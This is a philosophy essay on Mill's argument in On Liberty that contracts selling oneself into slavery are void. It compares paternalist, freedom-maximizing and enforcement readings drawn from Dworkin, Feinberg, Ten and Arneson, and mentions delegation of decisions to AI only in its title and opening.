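# Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery, and whether it applies to handing decisions to AI

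## The passage and the principle it seems to break

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) argued that society should leave competent adults free to run their own lives, even when they run them badly. In the last chapter he made what looks like an exception, saying that a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery should have no force. He discussed this in about a paragraph, and readers still disagree about his reason. The answer matters beyond slavery because the same reasoning might apply to other choices that a person cannot take back, such as some marriages or an assisted death. It might also apply to choices that a whole society makes, such as permanently handing its decisions to AI systems.

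### The liberty principle

Mill's rule, which commentators call the liberty principle or sometimes the harm principle, is that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, Mill writes, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He counts both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion as coercion, and thought public opinion the heavier burden in the England of his day. Other people may still argue with the person, plead with him, warn him or avoid him, but they may not force him or punish him for going his own way.

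Harm to others can justify coercion, but does not always. A candidate who wins a post in a competitive examination disappoints the losers, but Mill does not think the law should protect them from that. The principle also applies only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which for Mill excludes children and whole peoples he judged not yet able to improve through free discussion.

Mill calls conduct self-regarding when it directly affects only the agent, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". The word "directly" matters because Mill concedes that a man who ruins himself will usually grieve his family and may set a bad example. He thinks society may interfere only when the man breaks a definite duty to somebody. Someone who squanders the money he owes has wronged his creditors, and the law may punish him for that. Mill adds that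 the wrong would have been the same if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Because self-regarding conduct includes what others consent to, agreements are protected too. If several adults combine for a purpose that harms nobody else, and nobody has forced or deceived them, they have the same claim against interference as one adult acting alone.

Mill defends the principle by appealing to utility and forgoes any support from "the idea of abstract right." He understands utility broadly, as human well-being, including people's interest in developing themselves. He therefore has to show that people do better under the principle than without it, and he gives two main reasons for thinking they do.

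One of Mill's reasons against interference is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how their lives go. An official who overrules them has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the case. Mill thinks that when the public interferes, it will probably do so wrongly, since most people judge a neighbour's private life by their own tastes.

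The other ground is that choosing develops a person's faculties. Perception, judgment and self-control, like muscles, improve only with use. Somebody who lets the world pick his plan of life needs no faculty beyond imitation. Mill allows that he might still end up on a good path, but thinks he would be worth less as a human being. Mill also imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try lawsuits. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the imperfect men and women of his own time with them.

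In *Paternalism*, an essay on Mill's objections to coercing people for their own good, Dworkin argues that the first of these grounds supports only a presumption against such coercion, because individuals only usually know best and a utilitarian ought to allow for the exceptions. He finds a second strain in Mill, on which being able to choose is good whatever one chooses. He thinks only this strain could explain why Mill's ban is so absolute, though he suspects that it also permits more interference than Mill would have liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* similarly objects that the argument from knowledge gives no reason against interference that really does benefit the person. On the argument from development, interference will at least rarely succeed in this way, because much of a person's good consists in exercising the capacities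 that interference bypasses.

Slavery is a hard case for both grounds, for different reasons. A man may know his circumstances well and conclude that he would be better off with a master than he has been free. But as a slave he will have few chances to use the faculties that, on the second ground, make freedom worth having.

### The passage, step by step

Mill raises slavery while discussing contracts. If each adult may decide what concerns only himself, several adults may settle by agreement what concerns only them. Because their wishes may change, they often need to make binding agreements, and as a general rule people should keep them. Mill notes that every country's law probably allows exceptions. Courts do not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties, and they sometimes release a person from an agreement because it harms that person. His example of the second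 exception is the slavery contract, in which a person voluntarily agrees to become another's slave for life with no right to withdraw. The argument that follows has seven steps.

1. Such contracts are void. In England and most other civilised countries, Mill reports, a sale of oneself would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion". He plainly approves, and goes on to give the ground.

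2. A voluntary choice is evidence. Society leaves a person's voluntary acts alone out of "consideration for his liberty". What he chooses is probably desirable to him, "or at the least endurable", and on the whole his good fares best when he pursues it by his own means.

3. The seller gives up all later use of his liberty. He "foregoes any future use of it, beyond that single act". Two features of the bargain meet here: its totality, since it covers all of his choices and not only some, and its irrevocability, since he cannot later withdraw.

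4. The sale therefore defeats "the very purpose which is the justification of allowing him to dispose of himself".

5. His later condition lacks the support of continued choice. A man who stays in a hard job that he could leave shows, each day he stays, that he finds it bearable. A slave who stays shows nothing of the kind, because he cannot go.

6. Freedom does not include a freedom to end it. The principle, Mill writes, cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free", and permission to alienate one's freedom, that is, to transfer it so that one no longer holds it, is not freedom.

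7. These reasons reach further than slavery, but the "necessities of life" everywhere set a limit to them. People have to accept one restriction or another on their freedom all the time, though they never have to resign it altogether. (Mill goes on to consider, with the German writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, when people should be able to leave marriages and other engagements.)

Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, a mostly sympathetic book-length study, calls the argument unclear. The trouble begins at the fourth step, where Mill refers to a purpose without saying what it is. The second step offers two candidates, since society respects a person's choices both out of regard for his liberty and because they are a good guide to what is good for him. If the purpose is his liberty, the sale defeats it immediately, by its own terms, but if the purpose is his good, the sale defeats it only if slavery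 turns out badly for him, or at least leaves him unable to put things right if it does.

Steps two and five together make an argument about evidence, which does not depend on Mill's line about being free not to be free. That argument has a gap. By Mill's own reasoning, the seller's choice was some evidence that he would find slavery endurable. The fifth step does not cancel this evidence, because it shows only that the evidence becomes outdated and that the slave can never renew it. The sixth step reads as a point about what freedom is, and it would apply equally to a slave who turned out to be content.

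### Why the sale looks protected

A sane, well-informed man of forty with no debts or dependants might sell himself into slavery for life to a buyer who does not deceive him, and have the price paid to a hospital. Both parties consent and nobody else suffers. This looks like self-regarding conduct, so under the liberty principle society may warn the man or beg him to reconsider but may not overrule him. Mill nevertheless would have the courts set the bargain aside. He introduces the case as one where an agreement injures the person who made it, which is the sort of reason for interfering that the principle was supposed to exclude.

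Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery does not depend on duties to other people. Many people who sold themselves would abandon a spouse or a creditor, and Mill would let the law act on those duties, but he does not mention them in the argument, which also covers a man with no ties. Mill also calls trade a "social act", which places it within society's jurisdiction, but this does little to justify banning the sale. He says it about the sale of goods in general, and he still condemns a ban that puts a commodity out of reach, as an infringement of the buyer's liberty. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, a guidebook that defends the consistency of Mill's doctrine, points out that society may prohibit the sale of a thing whose only uses harm others, but that the thing for sale here is the seller's own person, and the buyer need not use it to harm anyone else.

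Mill also could not use an older argument against self-enslavement. John Locke held in his *Second Treatise* that a man has no power over his own life and so cannot, by contract or consent, give a master the power to take it. Ellerman (2024) contrasts this view with Roman slavery, in which a master could kill a slave with impunity. Mill starts from nearly the opposite premise: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Because he has given up appeals to abstract right, he cannot declare one part of that sovereignty untransferable without showing what good this does.

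Commentators disagree about the case. Ten thinks it casts doubt on Mill's rejection of interference for a person's own good, and then looks for a way to defend that rejection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the ban as a real but principled exception, and concludes that Mill's "one very simple principle" is too simple. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, reports critics' broader charge that Mill endorses coercing people for their own good in several passages. Riley denies that Mill is inconsistent. The disagreement is partly about what Mill wants the state to do.

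### Five things a state can do with the contract

A state can respond to a slavery contract in at least five ways. They differ in what happens to a slave who is content and to one who wants to leave.

| The state... | A slave who wants to stay | A slave who wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| enforces the contract | stays, with the law behind his master | goes back to his master, by force if necessary |
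| declines to enforce it | stays | can leave, and the master gets no help from the courts |
| declares it void | stays, as a free man who happens to serve | can leave, and the master has no legal claim to him |
| forbids it | may have to leave, whatever he wishes | can leave, and can call on officials to end the arrangement |
| punishes it | may face a penalty, as may his master | may face a penalty for having made the bargain at all |

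Declining to enforce a slavery contract is not quite the same as declaring it void. If a court only declines to enforce it, a master who has locked the slave in might still rely on the contract in his own defence, which he cannot do once the court has held it void.

Mill's position fits the second and third rows. The contract is null, and neither law nor opinion holds the slave to it. Opinion matters because Mill regards social pressure as a form of coercion, and neighbours who shamed a runaway into going back would be helping to enforce the contract. He does not propose arresting the parties, or stopping a man from serving another for the rest of his life if he goes on wanting to. Mill uses the example similarly in *The Principles of Political Economy*, his treatise on economics. He observes there that governments not only enforce promises but also decide which ones deserve enforcement.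 Courts refuse to uphold some promises, either to protect the person who made them or to serve some wider public policy. Mill gives self-sale as an example, which he says the courts of most European countries would declare void.

Dworkin draws a similar distinction. He lists laws that penalize an action, such as laws against duelling, separately from rules that merely make it difficult or impossible for people to carry out their plans. The first example in the second list is the invalidity of contracts for perpetual servitude. But he regards both lists as interference for the person's own good, so he does not think the milder method changes the kind of reason for interfering.

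Ten thinks the milder method makes a practical difference. On the defence he constructs for Mill, the state refuses legal recognition to contracts for perpetual slavery, but a person may still voluntarily become another's lifelong slave. Riley replies, in effect, that refusing to enforce the sale amounts to prohibiting it, because no reasonable buyer will pay for a slave who may leave the next morning. Both are partly right. Without enforcement nobody can get a price for himself, so the man who wanted the money for the hospital can't raise it this way. But someone who wants the servitude for its own sake, perhaps out of devotion, can have it for as long as he continues to want it, though without a guarantee that it will last.

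This narrows the puzzle but does not remove it. Mill describes the rule as limiting a person's "power of voluntarily disposing of his own lot in life", and he evidently thinks that such a limit needs a justification. He does not argue that a state which merely declines to act coerces nobody, which would make the liberty principle irrelevant. The law lets adults bind themselves in many other ways, but here it withholds that power from someone who has asked for it.

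### Two kinds of paternalism and four readings

Dworkin defines paternalism, roughly, as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer exclusively to the welfare, happiness, interests or values of the person coerced. He calls it pure when it restricts only the people it is meant to benefit, and impure when it restricts others as well. The ban on slavery contracts would be impure, since it also stops a willing buyer from making the purchase.

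The distinction between soft and hard paternalism matters more for Mill's consistency. Soft paternalism allows interference for a person's own good only when the choice is uninformed, impaired or otherwise not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism allows it even when the choice is informed and fully voluntary. Ten calls them weak and strong paternalism, and explains the difference by separating the soundness of the decision to act from the badness of the act's consequences. Soft paternalists interfere only if the decision is unsound and the consequences are bad, while hard paternalists require only bad consequences.

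Definitions of soft paternalism vary a little. *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) gives the usual one, in which the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism gives a narrower one, which permits interference only when it is necessary to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily and knowingly. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who allows the state both to prevent substantially nonvoluntary conduct and to intervene temporarily when it needs to find out whether conduct is voluntary.

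Ten reads Mill as accepting some soft paternalism and rejecting hard paternalism altogether. If Ten is right, banning slavery contracts on hard paternalist grounds would break Mill's principle. There are four readings of the passage, each with some support in Mill's words.

On the soft-paternalist reading, the ban is justified because a choice of slavery is not fully voluntary, or because the law must presume it is not. The best support for this reading is the second step of Mill's argument, where he holds that a person's choice deserves respect because it is evidence of what is good for that person. A choice that is not fully voluntary would be poor evidence.

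On the freedom-maximizing reading, a ban on selling oneself into slavery leaves a person with more freedom over a lifetime than the sale would. This fits Mill's remark that the seller gives up all future use of his liberty for the sake of one act.

The self-defeat reading is that a freedom to give up all freedom contradicts either the concept of freedom or the point of having it. This reading is based on Mill's phrases about defeating "the very purpose" and being "free not to be free".

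On the enforcement reading, the ban means that the law refuses to help a master coerce someone who no longer consents. This reading fits Mill's opening statement that neither law nor opinion enforces such a contract, and his later point that the slave is not "voluntarily remaining" where he is.

The soft-paternalist reading has the least direct support in the text. Mill calls the seller's act voluntary and never suggests in the passage that the man is confused, desperate or misinformed. The readings also differ on the man of forty, if he understood the bargain and never regretted it. On the enforcement reading, the law has had nothing to refuse, because nobody has coerced him. A soft paternalist could object only by presuming a defect in his choice that was not there. On the other two readings, his contentment makes no difference, because he has still given up his freedom.

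## The unsafe bridge: is the seller's choice defective?

Mill lets people use force on an adult for his own good in one sort of case, and the soft-paternalist reading treats the slavery contract as another instance of it. A few pages before the slavery passage, Mill imagines someone about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a public officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back. Mill denies that this really infringes the man's liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

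The permission is narrow, covering a man who does not know the bridge is unsafe and will certainly fall. Where there is only a risk, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children and for anyone who is delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Mill does not quite say what to do about a man who knows the bridge will certainly collapse and walks on anyway, though the liberty principle suggests letting him cross.

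Ten adds that the man may already have known the bridge was unsafe, and may resent being stopped. In that case the passer-by did nothing wrong, since he couldn't have known that the man knew, but it would be wrong to stop the man again.

A person who signs a slavery contract without realizing that it lasts for life is much like the man on the bridge, and a clerk could fairly refuse to register the contract until somebody had explained it to him. Someone who has read and understood the contract has already been warned. He knows that he will lose his liberty, and although he does not know whether he will be miserable, Mill allows only warnings against uncertain harms. The bridge case therefore supports a delay before the sale, and perhaps some questions. To show that the contract is always void, the soft paternalist has to find something wrong with the choice even after the contract has been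 explained.

### What can be wrong with a decision

Ten discusses ignorance, lack of control and undue influence as things that can make a decision unsound. A person may not know what an act will lead to, like a patient who takes a medicine without knowing its side effects, or he may misunderstand what the act is, usually because someone has deceived him. A person who lacks control may know the consequences but be unable to weigh them because of grief or strain. Ten also treats addiction as a lack of control, since the first decision to take a drug may be free but the later ones are less so.

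Undue influence is the hardest of these to define. Coercion clearly counts, but Ten thinks that money and custom sometimes do too. He describes an air hostess who had broken her company's regulations and agreed in writing to let the manager cane her, because otherwise she would have lost her job or her flying pay. A court convicted the manager of assault despite her consent. Ten does not think there is a sharp line between a fair inducement and an improper one. In his view, whether an inducement is improper depends on the person's reluctance, each side's bargaining strength, the relationship between them and the person's alternatives.

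Any of these defects could affect a sale into slavery. The seller may not really understand what decades of obedience are like, may sign in the week after his wife's death, or may need the money to feed his children. But a sale can be free of all these defects, as in the earlier example of the man of forty who sells himself to pay for a hospital. To refuse him, a soft paternalist has to presume that his choice is defective.

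### Feinberg's presumption

Joel Feinberg gives the most careful defence of such a presumption in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). He finds two strains in Mill, one concerned with what is good for people and the other with their right to govern themselves, and he prefers the second. On that view a man may ruin himself if he truly chooses to, so it matters a great deal whether the choice is truly his.

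In an essay excerpted at length in the textbook chapter *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg calls a choice fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and acts without coercion or compulsion. Neurosis, drink, excitement, misinformation and immaturity all make a choice less voluntary. Most choices fall between fully voluntary and fully involuntary. Feinberg thinks that the least voluntary choices are as alien to the person as somebody else's would be, and that protecting the person from them therefore does not violate Mill's principle.

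Feinberg gives the example of John Doe, who is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. People hardly ever do such a thing voluntarily, so a policeman may presume that Doe isn't acting voluntarily and stop him by force. But Feinberg insists that this presumption can be rebutted. If a tribunal finds, on evidence from Doe or anyone else, that he is calm, competent and free, it must let him go ahead. The tribunal decides whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise, and it should demand stricter evidence when the presumption against him is stronger.

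In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) considers a presumption that no one sells himself into slavery voluntarily. The presumption would be conclusive, meaning that no evidence could rebut it. He concedes that a person might sell himself voluntarily. But since the sale is total and irrevocable, he would demand a higher standard of voluntariness than for any other agreement, except perhaps suicide pacts and requests for euthanasia. The tests would be slow and expensive. Feinberg gives the expense little weight, because few people would apply and the buyer could pay. He worries more that even expensive tests would sometimes give the wrong result, so that some mentally ill people, for instance, would end up as slaves. He thinks it better to turn away a hundred people wrongly than to let one through wrongly. He concludes that the state "might be justified" in presuming that no such choice is voluntary.

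Invented numbers can show how the argument works. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to become slaves. A serious defect impairs the choice of 990 of them, and the other ten know exactly what they are doing. A good tribunal examines them all and approves 5 per cent of the impaired applicants and 90 per cent of the others.

| | Impaired applicants (990) | Sound applicants (10) |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal approves | about 50 | 9 |
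| The tribunal refuses | about 940 | 1 |

The tribunal gets about 95 per cent of its decisions right, yet about 50 of the 59 people it approves should never have become slaves. Impaired applicants so outnumber sound ones that even a small error rate among them produces more wrong approvals than there are genuine volunteers. A second, equally good tribunal could re-examine the 59. If its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would approve about eleven people, two or three of them impaired. In practice, though, a person who had fooled the first tribunal would probably be good at fooling the second.

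The proportions are guesses, and nobody knows what share of would-be slaves would be impaired. But Feinberg's argument does not depend on the share being near 99 per cent. If one wrongful enslavement is as bad as a hundred wrongful refusals, a complete ban does better than the same tribunal whenever more than about 15 per cent of applicants are impaired. The argument depends mostly on the hundred-to-one weighting, which Feinberg offers as a principle and does not derive from anything else.

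A weighting of that sort is fairly plausible. An applicant whom the tribunal wrongly rejects loses only the power to sell a guarantee that he will stay, while one it wrongly approves loses all his freedom and cannot correct the mistake. On this account, the totality and irrevocability of slavery matter because they make mistaken approvals so harmful. If slaves could leave whenever they wanted, an impaired applicant could leave once he could think clearly, and the tribunal could be much less cautious.

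### The volunteers the rule turns away

This is not a very convincing account of what Mill meant. He describes the seller's act as voluntary, and he doesn't apply to it the list of defects he had just used in the bridge case. Elsewhere he doubts that people can judge what will suit them in the distant future, which gives the soft-paternalist reading some support, but that doubt would apply to a calm and well-informed person too. Feinberg himself reads Mill's paragraph as an appeal to the seller's own good, particularly his future freedom, and offers the presumption as one of several better reasons Mill could have given.

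The presumption also makes the ban depend on how good the tests are. If psychiatrists invented a test that never made a mistake, the state would have to let sound applicants, including the man of forty, sell themselves. Feinberg would expect there to be others. He imagines people who want to atone for a sin, or to learn humility from the lowest position they can find, and thinks such motives need be "no crazier" than those of a hermit who goes to live in the desert. He also imagines a benevolent person who would accept slavery in return for an enormous gift to medical research, and asks whether this is any stranger than risking one's life to climb mountains. *A liberal argument for slavery* (*Journal of Social Philosophy*, 2003) gives a more sweeping defence of such contracts and also denies that consent to one must be involuntary or irrational. But Mill's claim that the principle of freedom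 "cannot require" the freedom to sell oneself does not seem to depend on how accurate psychiatric tests are.

The law would also have an odd reason for refusing the man of forty. Officials cannot reliably tell him apart from the people who do need protection, so it would refuse him for their sake rather than his own. This helps explain how a soft paternalist can support a ban that catches competent adults, since the ban is not meant to protect them. But Mill's principle does not obviously allow this sort of reason. The man has not endangered the impaired applicants. He wants something that they also want, and he loses a legal power so that the state can avoid making mistakes about them.

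The same reasoning could also justify interfering with choices that Mill wants to leave alone. Suppose that nearly everyone who walks onto a dangerous bridge at night is drunk or has not seen the warning sign, and that a policeman there often cannot tell who has thought about the risk. Since death is as permanent as slavery, Feinberg's calculation implies that the policeman should turn everybody back. But Mill says that when the harm is only a risk, the policeman should warn people and let the sober ones decide.

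Feinberg would not ban smoking, because many normal people knowingly accept the risk of lung cancer for the pleasure. The state may keep reminding them of the medical facts, and perhaps tax cigarettes, but it may not decide for them that the pleasure isn't worth the risk. So he would strongly presume that an unreasonable choice is not voluntary only when people in their right minds almost never make it.

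This keeps the argument from applying to every dangerous pastime, but it also counts a choice's rarity as evidence against it. That should have bothered Mill, who thought his contemporaries were too much alike and wanted more of them to be eccentric. Ten similarly argues that because people admire mountaineers and solo sailors, they readily believe the danger is worth it to those who face it, but when they disapprove of an activity, they tend to assume nobody gets much out of it. An official who has to decide whether a strange choice is voluntary may make the same mistake.

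A defender of the blanket rule can reply that every rule applies to some people it was not meant for, and that this one is worth having when mistakes are very grave and permanent and few people who choose competently lose by it. I think this justifies banning slavery contracts as a matter of policy. The ban would disappoint only a handful of people, who could still serve without a contract, whereas a ban on mountaineering would deprive many competent people of something they love. But the argument supports only a safety margin, whose size depends on facts about the applicants and the tests. It does not show that anything is wrong with the choice of a person who really has made up his mind.

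### Desperate sellers

Arneson wrote *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) partly in answer to Feinberg's essay. He defends Mill's ban on paternalism as absolute against Dworkin, who would sometimes restrict people's liberty to help them lead more rationally ordered lives, and against Feinberg, whose position he calls "a very severe hedging" of what Mill meant. So when he came to slavery, he could not appeal to a general permission to correct bad decisions, and he looked instead at the bargain between the two parties.

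According to Feinberg, Arneson compares slavery contracts to loans at extortionate interest. Both usually result from negotiations in which one side is far stronger, so the weaker side's agreement is not fully voluntary. Feinberg gives the example of a famine, in which a starving man will pay whatever the only seller of bread demands. If the state caps the price, it protects the man from a seller who was exploiting his hunger. It does not overrule him, because he wanted to eat without losing all his savings. Arneson thinks this kind of reasoning is realistic enough to justify "any anti-slavery or anti-usury laws that are in fact justifiable". The last few words leave open the possibility that a ban would not be justifiable if it covered people who sell themselves under no pressure.

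Feinberg doubts that Arneson's account is realistic for the United States of the 1980s. He accepts that if would-be slaves were typically desperate, laws against slavery contracts would be an extreme case of laws against usury, and the state could even punish people for advertising slavery to the desperate. But the most believable volunteers he can think of are idealists who have been offered millions. He thinks people have more typically accepted servitude under pressure in times of anarchy, such as after the collapse of the Roman Empire, when they needed the protection of powerful lords.

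Feinberg may be giving too much weight to the examples that interest philosophers. If a country opened a market in slaves, the people selling themselves would probably include more of the poor and indebted than philanthropists. But the comparison with usury has a weakness even for the poor. A cap on the price of bread helps a starving man only if the seller keeps selling. A ban on slavery contracts helps a desperate man only if somebody then offers him bread on easier terms or the state feeds him. Otherwise it takes away the one bargain he had. The comparison also depends on pressure, so it does not apply to the man of forty, who was under none.

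### Should so much depend on voluntariness?

Arneson later changed his mind about paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), he says that in 1980 he had tried, "not very consistently or successfully", to defend something close to hard antipaternalism. This is the view that society should leave a competent adult's choice alone if nobody forced it on him, even if he made it hastily or by mistake. He now thinks that hard paternalism is sometimes right, and that Feinberg's failure to refute it shows that nobody can.

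One of Arneson's arguments is that no moral right should be upheld regardless of the consequences. Infringements of the same right can be large or small. A minor safety rule, for example, infringes a person's right to run his own life far less than a theocracy that dictates every detail of it. If a small interference would save someone from a terrible fate, Arneson thinks it fanatical to refuse to interfere because the person chose that fate voluntarily.

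Arneson also thinks that Feinberg makes a fetish of voluntary choice. With good luck, people can have excellent lives without deliberating much, and with bad luck, they can be ruined by a series of careful, well-informed decisions. Arneson also finds Feinberg's middle position hard to defend. If the aim is to protect people from terrible results, it is odd to stop once their choices are voluntary enough. But if the aim is to let people run their own lives, it is odd to interfere with someone who is reckless by temperament and happy to be so. People who choose badly also tend to end up worse off, and Arneson suspects that antipaternalism mostly suits those who choose well.

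Arneson's most memorable case is the Pouting Young Adult, who decides to kill himself after a disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted or finding that someone else has adopted the rabbit he had picked out at an animal shelter. He is not mentally ill, and he knows that he would get over it, but at the moment he would rather die. Feinberg has to say that the young man has a right to kill himself if the choice is voluntary enough. Arneson thinks this is plainly wrong, and explains why by proposing a duty to make something worthwhile of one's life, for oneself or for other people. Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, agrees that the proposal fits people's intuitions about such cases. But he objects that it requires an "ideal-regarding" idea of a person's interests, which measures them against an ideal of a good life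 and not just against what the person wants. He sees this as a considerable drawback.

The most useful part of Arneson's article for the slavery contract is a test he applies to a different law. Feinberg had argued that a rule requiring people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season protects those who have not thought about the danger. Arneson imagines that everyone in the woods has thought about it, and that an accident would burden nobody else. He still finds the rule sensible, and infers that protecting careless hikers was never the main reason for it. We can apply the same test to slavery by supposing that the tribunal never makes a mistake and has certified a man as calm, informed and free. Many people would still not want a court to hold him to the contract for the rest of his life. If they are right, a defect in his choice cannot be the whole reason for the ban.

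Hard paternalism does not necessarily supply the rest of the argument. Mill could not adopt it without giving up the liberty principle, and even Arneson's version might let the man of forty go ahead, because he is selling himself to pay for a hospital. Arneson distinguishes vicious imprudence, which does nobody any good, from virtuous imprudence, in which a person reasonably gives up his own interests for a greater benefit to others. He says that a reasonable paternalist policy would aim only at the vicious kind.

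## Seat belts and term servitude: does the ban preserve the most freedom?

On the freedom-maximizing reading, even if a faultless tribunal found the man of forty calm, informed and free, the law would have a reason to stop him from selling himself, because he would have much less freedom over the rest of his life if he did. That reason holds whether or not slavery would make him miserable. It seems closer to Mill than an appeal to the man's welfare, because it limits one free choice for the sake of many later ones.

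Dworkin takes this view of the slavery passage in *Paternalism* (1972). He rejects Mill's argument about evidence because the seller chooses freely and may be right about his own interests. He rests the ban mainly on the seller's liberty to make future choices. He draws from this what he calls a very narrow principle, that the law may overrule a person for his own good "only to preserve a wider range of freedom" for him. He leaves open how many other laws the principle would support.

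### From slavery to seat belts

Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, reads Dworkin as extending the principle to seat belt and motorcycle helmet laws and to water fluoridation. These measures restrict people a little now and probably leave them freer later.

Seat belts are an easy case. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a driver has forty years ahead of him and enjoys 10 units of freedom in each. Driving without a belt raises his chance of dying on the road by half a percentage point, and a fatal crash would on average take away half of those 400 units. The belt then saves him one unit on average, or about five weeks of freedom. If he fastens it four times a day and takes five seconds each time, he loses less than four days over the forty years.

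The same calculation can also favour a ban on mountaineering. If a climber has a 5 per cent chance of dying on a mountain, he loses an expected 10 units by climbing, or a whole year of freedom. A ban would close only one of the thousands of pursuits open to him, so if every pursuit counts equally, it leaves him with more freedom.

Dworkin doesn't want to ban mountaineering. He says that a seat belt law is trivial and leaves driving as useful and enjoyable as before, whereas a ban on climbing would stop a person from doing something that may be central to his life and his sense of who he is. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how much climbing matters to the climber, which we can't learn by counting the choices he has left.

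Most of Dworkin's case for seat belt laws rests on consent. He asks what restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, weak or thoughtless. He compares these restrictions to insurance policies, which people would have most reason to take out against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Dworkin imagines a driver who knows the statistics but says that the nuisance of fastening a belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin thinks that a driver with ordinary plans and no taste for danger who says this is weighing things irrationally, and would admit after a bad accident that the nuisance hadn't been so great. Dworkin admits that he neglects his own belt, but his fault is ignoring a calculation he accepts.

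Ten replies that some drivers dislike belts more than other people suppose, or give the risk less weight relative to their present enjoyment. A legislator who tells them that they have misjudged the nuisance may only be replacing their values with his own. This objection is stronger against the argument from rational consent than against the argument from freedom. A pure freedom-maximizer doesn't need to say that the driver has misjudged anything, because he counts only freedom, not how much the driver dislikes the belt. But he must then also ignore how much the climber loves the mountains.

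Dworkin also wants safeguards. Officials would have to prove the harm they mean to prevent, and if they could prevent it without restricting liberty, they would have to do so, even if that were expensive. He would rather let two people ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one of liberty. On slavery, Feinberg leaned heavily the other way and would wrongly refuse a hundred applicants to avoid wrongly approving one. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because a person who ruins himself by becoming a slave also loses his liberty.

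### Adding up a life

This reading compares how much freedom a person would have over the rest of his life with and without the sale. If the man of forty has forty years left, at 10 units of freedom a year, he would have 400 units without the sale and none under a master who controlled everything he did. The ban therefore preserves far more freedom, however contented he would be as a slave.

A poor labourer of twenty-five also has forty years ahead of him at 10 units a year. An employer offers to pay for his schooling and his passage to a richer country if he will first serve seven years under the employer's complete control, with no right to leave early. Afterwards he will have a trade, savings and a wider choice of places to live, which raise his freedom to 14 units a year. Even if the seven years of servitude count for nothing, the remaining thirty-three give him 462 units. All these numbers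 are illustrative, but they show how the total changes with the length of service.

| Years of servitude | Years of freedom afterwards | Total freedom |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40, at 10 units | 400 |
| 7 | 33, at 14 units | 462 |
| 11 | 29, at 14 units | 406 |
| 12 | 28, at 14 units | 392 |
| 20 | 20, at 14 units | 280 |
| 40 | none | 0 |

On this reading, this servitude is acceptable for up to eleven years but not beyond. The reading also explains why slavery for life is special. Unlike someone who serves for a term, a slave for life has no later years in which to make up the loss.

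Mill would probably not have accepted the seven-year contract. Pérez Salazar discusses Mill's attitude to coolie labour in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*. Under this system, Chinese and Indian workers bound themselves to work abroad for a fixed term and could then go home or settle. In a letter to the American reformer Henry George, Mill argued that the United States should generally let Chinese immigrants in, but he wanted "the most stringent laws" against bringing them in under contracts that bound them to particular persons. He called all such obligations compulsory labour, "that is, slavery", and suggested making it a crime to enter into them.

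Mill's description covers every contract of the kind, however the worker fares afterwards. A defender of the reading could reply that few coolies got anything like the labourer's bargain, and that most ended up less free than they would have been at home. That may be true, but the description doesn't depend on it. Mill also goes further in the letter than in *On Liberty*, where he says only that the slavery contract is void. The letter is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that he was comparing lifetime totals of freedom.

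The reading may even require forcing people into servitude. If a gain in total freedom is a good enough reason to overrule a man who wants to be a slave, it seems good enough to overrule a labourer who wants to stay in his village. The state could bind him to the employer for seven years because he would be 62 units freer by the end. Parents and governments do something similar when they make children go to school, but Mill's principle exists largely to stop them from treating adults this way.

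Dworkin's wording can be read to avoid this problem. He says that paternalism may "preserve" a wider range of freedom, and the labourer who stays at home loses nothing he already had. The word "only" also makes protecting freedom a necessary condition for interference, not a sufficient one. On this more modest version, the state may stop people from giving up freedom but may not force them to acquire more. This is a better principle, but the totals do not explain it, because someone who cares only about the total has no reason to treat losing 62 units of freedom differently from never gaining them.

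Arneson distinguishes freedom from autonomy, which suggests what is missing. He uses "freedom" to mean the opportunity to act on one's desires, and "autonomy" to mean the right to make one's own voluntary choices in self-regarding matters and to take responsibility for the results. Forcing the labourer to emigrate would give him more freedom and less autonomy. Stopping the man of forty from selling himself would do the same, so Arneson's distinction is a better argument against forcing the labourer to emigrate than for banning the sale.

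### Can freedom be counted?

Freedom has no obvious unit. Choosing between forty brands of soap doesn't make a person freer than choosing between two religions, and someone who may travel but not speak his mind is not obviously more or less free than someone in the opposite position. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall asks what range of choices is best for a person, but declines to offer a formula for deciding when the range is adequate or ideal. Any formula would have to give some choices more weight than others, and the weights would reflect somebody's view of what is worth choosing.

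We don't need a formula to compare amounts of freedom in the case of slavery under a harsh master. If the slave has less freedom every year than he would otherwise have had, he has less in total on any reasonable scale. We need units only when a person loses freedom in some years and gains it in others, like the labourer, or trades one kind of freedom for another. The reading is therefore most secure where nearly everyone already agrees with it, and it becomes doubtful when people try to extend it.

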